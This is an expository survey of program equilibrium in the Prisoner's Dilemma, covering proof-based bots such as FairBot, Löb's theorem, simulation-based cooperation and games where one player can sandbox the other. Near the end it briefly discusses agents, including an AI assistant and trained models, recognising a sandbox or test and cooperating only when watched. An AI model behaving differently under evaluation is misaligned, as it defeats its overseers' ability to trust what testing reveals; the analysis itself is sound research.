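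Another remedy is to accept a wider set of texts. *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, by Nakayama, extends Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as copies of itself, so more pairs can cooperate. But a looser test may accept a program that resembles a cooperator and defects. Howard mentions a comparable idea in biology, the "green-beard effect", in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others who have it. A mutant with the label but without the helpfulness would exploit them. M is safe from this because it uses the whole program as the label, but for the same reason it rejects many programs that would have cooperated.

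Players who can agree on a text beforehand avoid the problem. It is more serious when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart and for several purposes at once.

### "I cooperate if you do"

A more tolerant program would naturally make its act depend on the other program's act, cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting otherwise. Van der Hoek and colleagues call an outcome *coherent* when the conditions in each player's program justify everything that player does. If both players submit this rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent, and the rule does not determine which one occurs. For some other pairs of rules, no outcome is coherent. Checking whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in their framework, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

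Kalai and colleagues illustrate the case with no coherent outcome using two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and offer to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each would have to be $50 below the other. If each shop instead undercuts its competitor's posted price of $500, both sell at $450. Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices likewise respond to the device the other player has chosen, not to the act that device produces. M also avoids the circularity, because it can check the other program's text without determining what that program will do.

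If each program runs the other to predict its act, the computation never ends, as happened with some of Danielson's pairs. Howard therefore requires every program in his tournament to finish within a fixed time. The outcome then depends on what the programs do when time runs out. If both defect in that case, they defect against each other, although each would have cooperated if its simulation had shown the other cooperating.

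Howard describes one case that avoids the circle. Suppose one program runs on a computer fast enough to work out what a slower program will do, and always does the same. The slower program then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so its author should make it cooperate. This works only because one program can finish predicting the other. Researchers have found two other methods for equally capable programs. A program can look for a proof that the other will cooperate, or it can run the other program but stop at random and cooperate (Oesterheld 2018, *Robust program equilibrium*).

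## Cooperation by proof

A program can learn what its counterpart will do without running it if it can find a proof. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the simplest program that does this FairBot. It reads the other program's text and follows one rule:

*If there is a proof that the other program cooperates with this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

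A proof here is a list of statements in a fixed formal system, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. It can describe programs because one can code any program as a number and express what the program does as a fact about numbers. The two programs can be written in different programming languages.

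FairBot is easy to predict against the simplest opponents. CooperateBot always cooperates, and a short proof shows this, so FairBot cooperates too and both get 2. DefectBot always defects, so no proof exists that it cooperates, and FairBot defects too. Both then get 0.

### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

A formal system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that its counterpart cooperates with it, so if the system is sound, the counterpart does cooperate. FairBot therefore never gets −1, whatever program it meets. This guarantee would fail if the system were unsound. For example, a system that could prove a contradiction could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with DefectBot.

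If B submits FairBot, the most A can get is 2, because getting 3 would require A's program to defect while FairBot cooperated. So if two FairBots cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium, a result that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also derives. But it is not obvious that two FairBots do cooperate.

### Two programs that seem to wait for each other

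Each FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. The first would seem to have to prove that the second will prove that the first will prove, and so on, which no finite proof could do. If so, both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

Almost everyone expects defection. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes later talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% of whom predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

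Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the rule, but the programs' texts are fixed, so only one can happen. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that the programs cooperate. His proof relies on a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement that φ has a proof in S. Löb's theorem says:

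If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

If the system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement.

Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. Anyone who trusts S will believe that if S proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But if S could prove this implication, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the conjecture, even if the conjecture is false. A sound system can therefore prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ. If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that S is consistent. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

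Take two FairBots, possibly with different texts. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows.

1. The first program's text shows that it cooperates if B has a proof. So S proves □B → A.
2. In the same way, the second program's text shows that S proves □A → B.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B.
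4. From these three steps, S proves that if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B".

Both programs therefore have the proof they need, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows what happens to the endless regress. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* gives a version of the proof in words, which begins by constructing a self-referential sentence Ψ: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate."

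1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so S can also prove that Ψ has a proof.
2. Ψ says that both programs cooperate if it has a proof. S can put this together with step 1 and prove that both cooperate.
3. If S proves that both cooperate, each program has the proof it is looking for, so both do cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly what Ψ says, so they amount to a proof of Ψ.
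5. Ψ therefore does have a proof, and by steps 1 to 3 both programs cooperate.

A single self-referential sentence replaces the endless chain of "the first agent proves that the second agent proves". The same argument does not work for mutual defection, because FairBot responds only to proofs of cooperation.

The argument does not require the two programs' texts to match. In Oesterheld's example, two programmers write the same idea in different words, and their programs defect against each other. If both had written a FairBot, the programs would have cooperated despite the different wording. Barasz and colleagues show that even the formal systems can differ, as long as both can prove everything that some suitable common system proves.

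### PrudentBot and the need for a stronger system

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with everyone. FairBot and another PrudentBot meet both conditions.

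PrudentBot can use Peano Arithmetic for the first test but needs a stronger system for the second. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, for example, PrudentBot must show that Peano Arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot must therefore prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which cannot be done within Peano Arithmetic. The stronger system, PA+1, adds this consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

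The test involving a third program is also necessary. Barasz and colleagues consider programs that, like FairBot, decide only from what they can prove about the other program's actions. If such a program checks only how the other program acts toward it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because once it has a proof that FairBot will cooperate, it cannot distinguish the two.

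FairBot and PrudentBot score exactly what Danielson's constrained maximizer and reciprocal cooperator did, respectively, against CooperateBot, DefectBot and each other. Danielson had to approximate his two rules so that his programs would reach a decision, whereas Löb's theorem determines what the proof-based versions do. The theorem does not remove the problem for Gauthier, since the more successful program, PrudentBot, again exploits unconditional cooperators.

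Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with the example of a cold virus. Someone with a cold could stay at home to avoid infecting friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. The example shows that an agent need not reciprocate every action that counts as cooperation in the payoff table. It is less relevant to an unconditional cooperator whose welfare matters, although Barasz and colleagues point out that caring about the virus would change the payoffs, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

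No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write another that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. They doubt that such programs would arise naturally, but have no formal way to exclude them.

### Searching with a limited budget

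The FairBot described so far can use proofs of any length, so no physical computer could run it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* studies a version with limited proof length, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). DupocBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Because the proof system is sound, DupocBot(k) never cooperates with a program that defects against it, whatever the value of k.

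CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses this rule and defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it. With a budget of 10 characters, CupodBot cannot complete the simple proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets −1. With a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Löb's theorem does not automatically carry over to limited searches. Each step in the argument for Ψ uses up characters, especially the step from having a proof to proving that one has it. The argument might always end up slightly too long for the programs whose behaviour it describes. Critch proved that this does not happen if the budget is large enough. Write □ₙφ for the statement that φ has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. His theorem says:

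If S proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold beyond which S proves p(k) for every k.

The function f sets the budget. If checking a proof takes work proportional to its length, f must grow faster than the logarithm of k. For two DupocBots, p(k) is the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy, and f(k) is k. The proof eventually fits within the budget because only the numeral for k gets longer as k increases. Raising the budget from a million characters to a trillion adds six digits to that numeral.

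Critch extends the result to programs with different texts. He calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its counterpart cooperates, and if its budget includes an allowance that increases with the length of the counterpart's text. Under mild conditions on the proof system and the allowance, any two G-fair programs cooperate once their budgets are large enough.

He also points out a conflict with causal decision theory. Suppose two DupocBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Causal decision theory seems to recommend that one of them print "defect" and collect 3, since neither printout affects the other. But DupocBot is unexploitable, so no program can get 3 from it. Whether a program's counterpart cooperates depends on the program's text, which the counterpart reads before either program acts.

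Time is a more practical difficulty. A program that tries every possible string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, the order of the search makes no difference to the theorem. If both programs try the known proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. This works for programs that the proof's author had in mind, but programs written independently would need a more general search. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell left open the problem of showing two such programs cooperating on an ordinary computer, though they expected it to be possible.

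### When the friendlier program does worse

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect, and it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Although this makes it look more cooperative than DupocBot, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* proves that two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. A proof that both will defect would cause both to defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

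The same two CupodBots would cooperate and get 2 each if their budgets were too small to find that proof. They do well only as long as neither can work out what the other will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell conclude that institutions about to open their procedures to each other should first move from CupodBot's kind of policy to DupocBot's. Otherwise, inspection could end cooperation that had depended on neither institution knowing what the other would do.

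The argument also works for programs that act with some randomness. A program can look for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperate with probability q itself. For large budgets, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. When q is 0.9, the probability is at least 0.8 in general and 0.81 with independent choices.

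Programs can also search for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC, from the 2022 paper, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate. DIMCID, from the same paper, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell left the proof that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot as an easy exercise.

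Duclaux and colleagues prove that this answer is wrong for large budgets. If DIMCID finds a proof of its conditional, it defects. "I cooperate" is then false, which makes the conditional true whatever the other program does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore yield a proof of the conditional, which would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so DIMCID defects against every opponent.

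### Checking the results by machine

Mistakes like this are one reason Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs whose core program checks every step. Earlier work had assumed only that the proof system met certain conditions, but they chose a specific one: Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

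The formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Language-model agents wrote most of it, while the human researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so a reader does not have to trust the agents. But a reader still has to check that the ten definitions, which build on an existing library of formal logic, describe the intended programs, because Lean cannot verify this. Lean checks proofs of what the programs would do in the contests instead of running them, because searching through every proof up to the limit would take far too long.

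One of these proofs settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. They expected DupocBot to defect and CupodBot to cooperate. The obvious argument for this outcome works only if the proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" alike, which nothing guaranteed. That symmetry is needed to make the two programs exact mirror images, so that they must act in opposite ways. DupocBot would then have to be the one that defects, because it cannot be exploited.

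The proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose treats the symbols for cooperation and defection alike. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so one program's search succeeds exactly when the other's mirror-image search does. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the base game's payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1 for every budget. This argument covers only the chosen proof system, and a system that handled the two acts differently would need a separate argument.

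In this contest, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Each program searches for a proof of the move the other actually makes, but neither move has a proof that fits within the budget.

### When a search fails

For the same reason, some other contests remain undecided. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program, CupodTrollBot, that searches for a proof that its counterpart's text is CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove this, which requires a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

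When a program's search of k symbols fails, a proof of what the program does as a result cannot always fit within k symbols. Suppose it always could. Consider a program that searches up to k symbols for a proof that it will defect against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. A sound system cannot contain such a proof within k symbols, because the program would find it and cooperate. So the search fails and the program defects. By the assumption, a proof that it defects then fits within k symbols. But the program would have found that proof and cooperated, which is a contradiction.

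This does not settle what DupocBot does against CupodTrollBot. If DupocBot finds its proof, both cooperate, and if not, DupocBot defects and gets 3. Showing that it finds the proof would require answering an open question in logic about how many symbols a system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can always prove this for a given n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. The length of the shortest such proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n, but logicians don't know whether about n symbols would be enough.

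PrudentBot has the same difficulty when its budget is limited. The original PrudentBot could use PA+1 to show that a search fails, but adding an axiom does not help when the obstacle is proof length. Duclaux and colleagues construct a bounded PrudentBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had asked for, and show that it defects against CooperateBot. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with copies of itself depends on the open question. Of the 78 pairings of the twelve programs in their main table, 69 have a definite outcome.

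The undecided pairings make little difference to one of their simulations. It uses eight programs and the payoffs of the base game, and a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation when the researchers assumed that the doubtful proofs did not fit, and 959 did when they assumed the opposite. DupocBot survived in every population in the first set. However, this shows only how it does among these eight programs, each of which can read the others completely. (The same paper also studies programs with limited information about each other.)

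### From short programs to trained models

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." They call the setup artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require intractably long computations. Duclaux and colleagues likewise say that much work remains to connect their "toy programs" with large neural networks.

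The first two steps in the proof that two FairBots cooperate require proving, for each program, that it will cooperate if there is a proof that the other cooperates. For FairBot, this follows from a single line of its code. A trained model's behaviour depends instead on billions of weights, and nobody can yet prove a comparable statement about a large neural network.

Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does, so a complete record of a network's calculation on one input would prove its output for that input. But the record would be enormous, and it would prove nothing about other inputs, so it would not establish the general rule that Löb's argument needs.

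Critch, Dennis and Russell are more hopeful about agents that don't use formal logic. They argue that the theorem applies to any agent that can represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and how much effort they take. A highly general reasoner would probably have all of these abilities. They also draft a document in which two institutions that have inspected each other state that both will cooperate because both can read the document. A language model might well follow an argument like that, but it can also be convinced by a bad one. If it cooperated whenever it was persuaded that its counterpart would, it could therefore be exploited. FairBot is safe from this because a sound proof system never proves anything false.

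DupocBot would also defect against honest, cooperative programs whose code is too tangled to analyse, because it cooperates only when it can verify the other program's cooperation within its budget. A neural network that cooperated with DupocBot would therefore probably get −1, while DupocBot got 3.

The owner of a trained model could let a DupocBot make the final decision, much as B could hand its computing time to a program in the dataset case. The counterpart would then need a proof only about the DupocBot, not about the model, but would still have to know that the model could not override the DupocBot.

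## Cooperation by simulating the counterpart

A program can also find out what its counterpart will do by running it. The obvious rule is to run the counterpart on one's own source code and copy its action. If both programs follow this rule, they keep running each other, as some of Danielson's pairs did, and neither ever chooses an action.

### A small chance of cooperating at once

Oesterheld repaired the rule by adding one line. His program is called the ε-grounded FairBot, or here the grounded FairBot:

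*With probability e, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program on this program's text and do what it does.*

Suppose both players submit this program with e = 0.05. A's program has a one-in-twenty chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs B's program, which has the same chance, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after n runs is 0.95ⁿ. This is about 0.6% after 100 runs and approaches zero as n grows, so the chain stops with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates without running its counterpart. The program that ran it copies that move, and so does each program before it, back to A's. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate, however small e is.

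The rule resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A program that cooperates without running its counterpart is like a tit-for-tat player in the first round. Oesterheld shows how to take any repeated-game strategy that reacts only to the other player's last move and turn it into a program for the one-shot game. The resulting program is as exploitable as the original strategy.

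To check that neither player gains by submitting something else, it helps to split up the payoffs of the base game. A player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if its counterpart cooperates. Suppose B submits the grounded FairBot, and A submits a program that cooperates with it with probability c. B's program cooperates at once with probability e and otherwise copies a run of A's program, so it cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)c. A's expected payoff is

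3[e + (1 − e)c] − c = 3e + (2 − 3e)c.

If e is below 2/3, A's expected payoff increases with c, so A does best by always cooperating. With e = 0.05, A gets 0.15 by always defecting, 1.075 by cooperating half the time and 2 by always cooperating. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, adds that e can be zero in one of the two programs, since the other stops the chain of simulations.

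Unlike FairBot, the grounded FairBot can be exploited. Against a program that always defects, it still cooperates with probability e, so its average payoff is −e, the lowest it can expect against any program. A smaller e reduces the loss but makes the chain longer. The average number of runs is (1 − e)/e, which is 19 when e is 0.05 and 99 when e is 0.01. In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan called running the chain "a little bit wasteful". Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler able to recognise two grounded FairBots could pick the chain's length at random and skip the runs.

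### Which programs it can work with

The grounded FairBot can run its counterpart's program without having to analyze it. Cooper and colleagues consider this its main practical advantage over proof-based programs when the counterpart is something like a large neural network. The grounded FairBot also responds only to what the other program does, so two programs that express the same rule in different code will still cooperate.

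The grounded FairBot can also cooperate with proof-based programs. DupocBot, for example, can easily prove that the grounded FairBot will cooperate if DupocBot does, because the grounded FairBot copies the action it simulates. Oesterheld shows that DupocBot can then use Löb's theorem to prove that the grounded FairBot will cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot, and the grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. If PrudentBot instead accepts a proof that defection is sufficiently likely, the two cooperate.

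Like FairBot, the grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Filan thought this a serious drawback, because most things that would "cooperate" unconditionally, such as the water bottle in front of him, are not agents. Oesterheld was less sure that a program should exploit a CooperateBot written by a strategic opponent. The opponent might have chosen at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the other program's cooperation.

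### More than two players

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to cooperate at once with probability e and otherwise run both of the others. Each run that doesn't cooperate at once starts two more, so if e is below 1/2, the number of runs tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues show that in this case the probability that everything eventually stops is at most e/(1 − e), which is about 5% when e = 0.05.

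A program could instead run just one of the other players' programs, chosen at random, and copy its action. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who defects in response punishes everyone. It fails when the players have to punish whoever defected first. If player 1 runs player 2's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was responding to a defection by player 3.

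Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program set in advance how many levels of simulation to run. The program reads a list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below e. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on copies of the list with some numbers removed from the start, so the simulated programs get lower counts and eventually reach zero. Because the program has everyone's actions at each level, it can identify who defected first. It must also store the results of earlier runs, or it would repeat the same simulations so often that its expected running time would be infinite for small e.

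If all the programs read the same list, they can sustain almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can. Cooper and colleagues prove that any payoffs the players could obtain, including by a joint lottery, are possible in equilibrium if each player gets more than its security level. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* also extends Oesterheld's program to more than two players and covers cases where cooperating requires knowing the other players' private information.

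The programs can sustain less if each has its own private list. Cooper and colleagues illustrate why with an example of three pirates sharing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. The threat that the other two will hire lawyers should deter a defector, who would get 9 instead of 10.

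But suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and bases this choice on a number so far down the list that it stays the same in every simulation another pirate's program runs. In pirate 2's simulations, pirate 1 then defects every time with probability 3/4 and never with probability 1/4. The same is true in pirate 3's simulations. The two sets of results are independent of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does. With probability 9/16, both other pirates hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 averages 13, from a 3/4 chance of 14 and a 1/4 chance of 10. Pirate 1 therefore expects 10.75, which is better than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still expects about 10.66.

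Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by running each other can't sustain full cooperation among these pirates without shared random numbers, provided they don't punish by failing to halt. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain it without shared random numbers because they compare each other's text and so detect any change with certainty.

The difficulty disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each determined by one player's action. Punishment then works whether or not it coincides with the defection that provoked it, as long as it happens often enough. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, private lists are enough to sustain any payoffs that independent strategies could produce and that give every player more than its security level. The base game is one of these games, since each player loses 1 by cooperating and gains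 3 when the other cooperates.

Sometimes one player has to run the other's program more than once. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can send it to player 2, and the amount doubles when sent. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program sends the money if a single run of player 2's program returns the $4. If player 2's program does so with probability f, player 2 expects f(6 − 4f), which is highest when f is 3/4, so player 2 cheats a quarter of the time. If player 1's program sends the money only when two independent runs both return the $4, player 2 expects f²(6 − 4f), which is highest when f is 1. In the dataset case, a single run is enough, because B expects f(3 − f) if it pays with probability f and so does best by always paying.

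### Paying to simulate

In these examples, player 1's program always runs its simulations. An agent that can choose may skip them if they require resources. Kovařík and colleagues study this choice in games where only one player can simulate the other.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

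| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble defects often enough that Alice walks out. Suppose Bobble shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and find out what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate. But then Alice would have no reason to pay, and if she stopped, Bobble would have a reason to defect.

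In one equilibrium, both sides randomise. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble defects, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. If it defects, it gets $150,000 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when she trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, compared with nothing if she walks out.

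Alice does not simulate more when simulation is cheaper, as this table of equilibria at different costs shows (all amounts are in thousands of dollars).

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |

The cost of simulation doesn't affect how often Alice simulates, because that depends on how much Bobble would gain by defecting. When simulation is cheaper, Bobble defects less often, and Alice gets the whole benefit. If simulation costs more than $20,000, she does better to walk out. Walking out without simulating is also an equilibrium at lower costs, so being able to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

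Both players can gain here because only a lack of trust stands in the way of cooperation. In other games that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, the effects vary:

- In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit.
- In some games, only the simulated player benefits. If the simulator is going to see its act and adapt to it, the simulated player can commit to the act that suits it best. In one example, the players get 2 and 1 without simulation, with the simulator's payoff first. Cheap simulation adds an equilibrium in which they get slightly less than 1 and 2.
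- Both players can lose if cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose B would join a profitable venture only if it could keep one of its moves secret. If A can predict that move, B stays out and neither gets the profit.

### When the counterpart's random choices are hidden

Alice's programmer finds out exactly what the assistant will do, but this may be impossible if the assistant uses a source of randomness that nobody can predict. Simulation then reveals only how likely each action is. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent who could predict each move would win every time, but knowing only the probabilities would give no advantage.

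In their version of the trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan. If she trusts it and it cooperates, they each gain 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the robot first costs her 2. Suppose Bob is about to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could instead submit one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after seeing that probability. By the same reasoning, he can keep lowering the probability until trusting is barely worthwhile for her, at 100/120, or about 83.3%. He doesn't have to leave her enough to cover the cost of simulating, because she has already paid it by the time she decides whether to trust the robot.

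A robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time gives Alice an average of 0.2, which is less than the 2 she paid. She is therefore better off not simulating, and without simulation she walks out. The paper proves that this kind of simulation never helps when the simulated agent sees what the simulator has done before it acts. In the dataset case, for example, A would deliver as long as B paid more than a third of the time, so B would pay only slightly more often than that, and A would gain almost nothing by finding out whether B would pay.

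A's program can make B always pay by running B once, as shown earlier, because the program is committed to acting on that single run. If B pays 90% of the time, the program refuses to deliver 10% of the time, so even slight unreliability hurts B. If A instead learns the 90% figure from simulation and is free to do whatever is best for itself, it delivers every time, and B has no reason to be more reliable than A needs it to be.

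Simulation can still help if Alice has a good alternative to trusting fully. Suppose she can trust the robot partially. If it then cooperates, she and Bob each gain 10, and if it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell how much she has trusted it. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob. In equilibrium, Bob mostly submits a robot that cooperates slightly more often than that, and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating. If simulation is cheap enough, both make a profit.

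Kovařík and colleagues also find that simulation is beneficial in some games that combine trust and coordination problems. Where privacy matters, players can do better if simulation reveals only the probabilities of an act rather than the exact act. But they show that determining whether this kind of simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so there is unlikely to be a simple general rule for when it does.

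### Agents that may be in a simulation themselves

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* considers a device that simulates copies of two agents playing a base game together and shows both agents the result before they play it themselves. If the copies have no such device, the simulation does not lead the agents to cooperate. An agent that has just watched a simulation knows that it is the real agent and that its counterpart will not see its act in time to respond, so it defects.

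The result changes if the simulated agents also have the device and watch a simulation before they act. To prevent an endless chain, the device has a small chance, such as 1%, of not running a simulation each time it is used. The agents at the deepest level act without having seen anything. The agents one level up watch them and then act, and this continues up to the real agents. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs. An agent that has watched, for example, 40 levels of simulation below it does not know how many levels are above it.

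Suppose both agents follow a version of grim trigger in which they cooperate unless some simulation below shows a defection. Let p be the probability that the device runs a simulation when asked. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − p. If it is real and defects, it gets 3. If it is a simulation and defects, the agents above see this and defect, so the real agent gets 0. Defecting therefore yields 3(1 − p) on average, while cooperating yields 2, so the agent cooperates if p is above 1/3. When p is 0.99, defecting yields an average of 0.03.

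The 1/3 threshold is the same as for grim trigger in the repeated base game. The paper proves that, in general, joint simulation gives the players the same expected payoffs as an indefinitely repeated game in which they value each round at a fraction p of the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round.

The agents don't need evidential decision theory to cooperate. A simulated agent's act causes the real counterpart to respond, because the counterpart sees the act. But the simulated agent has to care about the real-world payoff rather than what happens in the simulation.

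Because of this equivalence, joint simulation shares the drawbacks of repeated games. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and some other equilibria are unfair. In one, an agent must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by 10. According to the paper, players can be expected to use the device only if each hopes to do better than without it, since both would have to hand their decision to an agent that the device can run. This would limit the harm as long as taking part is voluntary.

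A known limit on the number of levels can also undermine cooperation. If the device never runs more than three levels, an agent that has seen three knows it is real and defects. An agent that has seen two then has no reason to cooperate, since the agents above it will defect anyway, and the same reasoning applies down to the deepest level. In the base game, no agent cooperates, although in some other games even a limited number of levels can help.

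### What happens if the agent can tell

For joint simulation to work, the device must run the agents faithfully, and they must be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Otherwise an agent can cooperate in every simulation and defect when it is real. The simulations then provide no evidence about the real agent, and both real agents defect. The same assumption matters for Alice, who learns nothing from the sandbox if Bobble's assistant can recognise it. (Trained models that recognise tests raise this problem too.)

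The simulation doesn't have to fool the agents completely. Suppose an agent in the base game finds a clue that raises its probability of being real to r. If its counterpart will still cooperate, defecting is worth 3r and cooperating is worth 2, so the agent defects only if r is above 2/3. When p is 0.99, the agent starts with only a 1% probability of being real, so a weak clue doesn't change its choice, but a single reliable one is enough to end cooperation.

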